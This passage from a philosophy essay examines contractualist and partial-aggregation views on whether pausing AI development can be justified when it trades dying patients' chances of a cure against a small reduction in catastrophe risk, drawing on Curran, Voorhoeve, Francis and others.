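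The argument in *Comparing Harms* addresses consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are. Contractualists can accept its ranking of outcomes and still deny that we may let someone die to prevent headaches. In Curran's example, a bystander can pull a lever to stop a train before it hits an unconscious man on the track, but this will make all the passengers slightly late. She would have to pull it even if enough delays added up to something worse than a death, because no passenger suffers more than a short delay, and weighing other people's delays against the man's life would be disrespectful to him.

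These reasons are convincing when the smaller burdens are trivial. But death in an AI catastrophe is not trivial, so it is much less obvious that adding up people's risks of it is wrong.

### When a smaller complaint is relevant

Partial aggregation is a middle way that lets us add up only the complaints relevant to the strongest one. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A follow-up, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015), considers the manager of a public health system who can save one young adult from fatal appendicitis. With the same money, the manager could instead prevent some number of cases of paraplegia or of mild headache.

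Voorhoeve thinks that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but that no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, about 64% agreed with both judgments. Another 31% thought that no number of either could outweigh a death, and 4% thought that enough of either could. As Voorhoeve admits, we can infer little about the general public from this sample.

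Voorhoeve explains which complaints count by starting from the idea that each of us may care somewhat more about our own life than about a stranger's. Suppose you can use your own money either to save yourself from paraplegia or to save a stranger from a fatal illness. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but you don't have to do it. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death, however many people have them. Voorhoeve concludes that we should count a complaint if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing one.

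This account has an odd consequence, which Norcross and others have criticised. Suppose that a severed finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If we can save either 1,000 people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, we should save the fingers. If we are given a third option, saving one person from death, the fingers become irrelevant and we should save the 1,000 from paraplegia. So the third option changes which of the other two we should choose, even though we don't take it. Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. You may refuse to give your spare room to an asylum seeker because you prefer to live alone. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead.

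*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) attacks partial aggregation through cases that involve risk. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes a case with the same structure. After a cruise ship sinks, one passenger is on a desert island and will die of thirst. All the others are on a second island, where mild dehydration will give them migraines. We can take water to only one island, and nobody knows which passengers are on which island.

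If we go to the desert island, everyone has a migraine and nobody dies. If we go to the other island, one passenger dies and everyone else is fine. Partial aggregation tells us to save the person on the desert island, whoever it is, so it seems that we should go there. But if there are enough passengers, each of them might prefer us to go to the other island, because a tiny risk of death seems worth taking to avoid a migraine. Horton finds it bizarre to insist on saving a known person from death, however many migraines we could prevent instead, but to prefer preventing migraines when we don't know who will die.

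Horton also uses cases in which we make several decisions in a row. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar problems arise without any risk, because their source is a conflict between partial aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Wu thinks we should reject those principles. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, answers the further objection that, on some versions of partial aggregation, a losing group can start to win even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims than the losing group has.

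### The choking child

Voorhoeve's account covers only choices whose results are certain. Curran extends it to risk with her Sacrifice Test. Under this test, one complaint is relevant to another only if a person may refuse to bear the first burden when bearing it would save someone else from the second.

In Curran's case Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is there to help, and the child will probably die without his help. Harry can't see any traffic, but the road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Curran thinks most people would agree that he must cross. A complaint about a tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when someone else is very likely to die.

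The citizens' complaints in the case of Arthur's ten patients fail in the same way. Nobody may let a stranger die merely because saving them would raise the chance of a fatal catastrophe by five in ten million. Curran concludes that the citizens' complaints are as irrelevant to the patients' as headaches are to a death, so Arthur may not add up the citizens' complaints, even though there are 100 million of them. She reaches this conclusion whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes. Some people have told her they would judge differently if saving the child meant entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She isn't sure she agrees, and trusts our reactions to everyday risks more.

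Francis draws the opposite conclusion from another case. A hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. We can either save the Texans or remove the danger to New York. Removing the danger would save 800 lives on average, and Francis thinks we should do that.

The argument starts with a lottery that will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers and kill them. If we can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, we should surely save the 800. Partial aggregation allows this only if each New Yorker's complaint about a one in 10,000 risk of death is relevant to Ted's complaint about certain death. Francis also holds, as in the case of Bill's lottery ticket, that what might happen to other people can't affect whether a complaint is relevant. So the New Yorkers' complaints must still be relevant when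 either all of them will die or none will.

An ex ante contractualist can deny that individual complaints require us to save the 800. An ex post contractualist can reply that 800 people are certain to die in the lottery, whereas in the original case probably no New Yorker will. Still, Harry's case may mislead us because he is alone. Suppose all eight million New Yorkers had to cross a road to save the child, each with a separate one in 10,000 chance of dying. About 800 people would die to save one child, and hardly anyone would think the city had to accept this. If crossing only gave each of them a headache, many of us would think they should cross. Small risks of death seem to add up in a way that headaches do not, at least when we can be sure that some people will die.

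### Judging relevance before discounting

Curran discounts the citizens' complaints before she asks whether they are relevant to the patients'. She credits Kowalczyk with the objection that we could test relevance first. Death in an AI catastrophe is as bad as death from an illness, so the citizens' undiscounted complaints are relevant. If we then discount and add them, 100 million complaints at five ten-millionths of full strength are equivalent to 50 deaths. This outweighs the complaints of the ten patients, so Arthur should fund the research.

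Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would make many journeys much shorter, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. We would normally allow such a route. If we judge relevance first, however, we compare the passengers' convenience with a death, and convenience is irrelevant to a death. We could then never put anyone at risk of death for the sake of smaller benefits, however tiny the risk.

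This reply does not defeat every version of the objection. Kowalczyk describes a view that considers each possible outcome separately. We add up only the relevant harms in each outcome, then average the totals, weighted by probability. The passengers' time is irrelevant if a plane falls on the islander, but it counts in full if no plane falls, because then nobody dies. Since a crash is so unlikely, we may open the route. In Arthur's choice, the research still comes out ahead by 50 to ten, and a pause that prevented a catastrophe with a probability of 5% would easily outweigh the deaths of 20,000 patients.

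But Francis shows that this view has a serious flaw of its own. Suppose Ted has a 99% chance of dying in a lottery, and we can either stop the lottery or save 99 million people from broken fingers. The broken fingers count in full in the 1% of cases in which Ted would live, which gives an expected total of 990,000 broken fingers. That could easily outweigh 99% of a death, so we would have to let the lottery go ahead.

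Kowalczyk, who does not endorse the view, adds another problem. One person on island A will die without our medicine, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Suppose partial aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. We are in thick fog and know only that we are near one island and could instead sail to one farther away, where people would have a stressful wait. Three possibilities are equally likely: A is near and B far, B is near and C far, or C is near and A far. In each case, we should sail to the farther island. Yet every islander has a one in three chance of rescue whether we choose the nearer island or the farther one, and would rather not wait. If we judge each outcome separately, we have to choose the farther island, which makes everyone's prospects worse.

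Francis proposes a different solution, which is to discount a harm by its probability when judging whether a complaint is strong enough to make other people's complaints irrelevant, but not when judging whether it is strong enough to count. The islander's tiny risk of death therefore doesn't make the passengers' complaints irrelevant, while the New Yorkers' small risks still count against the Texans' certain deaths. Francis also discounts each complaint by its probability when adding up those that count.

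This view has the implication that Horton finds bizarre. Given a choice between saving one random Californian's life and sparing everyone in Texas a migraine, Francis would prevent the migraines if there were enough of them. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and making these systems accounts for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet few of us think it obvious that airlines must do without them. We would be more inclined to object if the manufacturing poisoned a few known people with a rare allergy.

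### Whether a healthy person may refuse a 5% risk

The disagreement between Curran and Francis concerns very small risks, but a pause might lower the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points. To apply the Sacrifice Test, we can imagine that one in twenty people who cross Harry's road is killed. Harry would be a hero if he crossed to save a stranger's child, but he surely wouldn't have to. A complaint about a 5% risk of death therefore passes the test, even against a patient who is certain to die without AI.

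The table shows how the test might apply to risks of different sizes. Curran's cases support the answer for the smallest risk, and the other answers are open to dispute.

| Extra risk of death | Where a change of this size arose | May someone refuse it to save a stranger's life? | Average deaths if eight billion people bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million | Arthur's AI research | No | 4,000 |
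| 1 in 10,000 | The New Yorkers | Probably not | 800,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | The volcano above the city | Unclear | 4 million |
| 1 in 100 | A pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | Probably | 80 million |
| 1 in 20 | A pause that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% | Yes | 400 million |

If we may add up people's complaints, patients would need enormous numbers to match the healthy. Suppose the pause cost each patient an 80% chance of survival and made each of eight billion people five points safer. Each patient's complaint would then be sixteen times as strong as a healthy person's, and it would take 500 million such patients to match the eight billion. By Bostrom's figures, about 124 million people will die of all causes in two years. Even if each of them had an 80% chance of being saved by AI, their complaints would add up to about 99 million expected deaths, a quarter of the 400 million on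 the other side. If the pause lowered the risk by only one point, the patients' total would be larger, at 99 million to 80 million, but hardly any of those 124 million people really have such a good chance of a cure.

Patients who lose less from a pause can make fewer of other people's complaints irrelevant. If a pause lowers a patient's chance of survival by only two percentage points, the comparable case is one where we could spare a stranger a 2% risk of death by taking on a risk ourselves. It seems that we may refuse a risk of one in 1,000 in that case for the same reason that Harry may refuse a 5% risk when the child is certain to die, since each risk is a twentieth of the one the other person faces. Even a pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point might then give healthy people complaints that we could add up.

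However, this argument has a gap, because Curran says that a complaint is relevant *only if* it passes the Sacrifice Test, so passing may not be enough. Voorhoeve's own criterion has no such gap, since it counts any complaint we can sympathise with in this way, but it was made for choices without risk. Curran also thinks Arthur would disrespect the ten patients by adding up the citizens' complaints, because he expects nobody else to die if he treats the patients. A government that imposes a pause is in a similar position, because the pause has a 95% chance of not preventing a catastrophe.

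The government can still give the dying woman a much better justification than Arthur could give his patients. It can tell her that there is a one in twenty chance that, without the pause, everyone she knows who would otherwise have lived will die. She may think this is not a good enough reason to let her die, but it is hard to see how it disrespects her. Francis thinks that even considering a risk of one in 10,000 would not disrespect the Texans.

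A contractualist who accepts partial aggregation therefore has good reason to permit a pause that lowers the risk by several percentage points, even if a few patients lose an excellent chance of a cure. But a contractualist who compares people only in pairs must still side with those patients.

### Two intuitions that may not fit together

Curran ends her paper without choosing a side. She still thinks a plausible theory should not require us to let the man on the railway track die so that passengers can be on time, and that it should at least permit us to protect people against catastrophes and natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently do both.

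Scanlon now sees "some serious problems" in his own formulation of contractualism. He does not think that a conflict with our firm judgments is enough by itself to settle whether the theory is right. We might give up the judgment, change which reasons count for rejecting a principle, or abandon the theory. He also mentions a more troubling possibility, that morality can't achieve its aim of being justifiable to everyone.

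The conflict Curran describes is sharpest when we can lower the risk only slightly. If a pause lowers it by five percentage points, then under partial aggregation a government may count the danger to eight billion people, and the bystander must still stop the train. If a pause lowers it by only a few chances in a million, each healthy person is in Harry's position, and we have to decide whether eight billion people may together refuse what each would have to accept alone.
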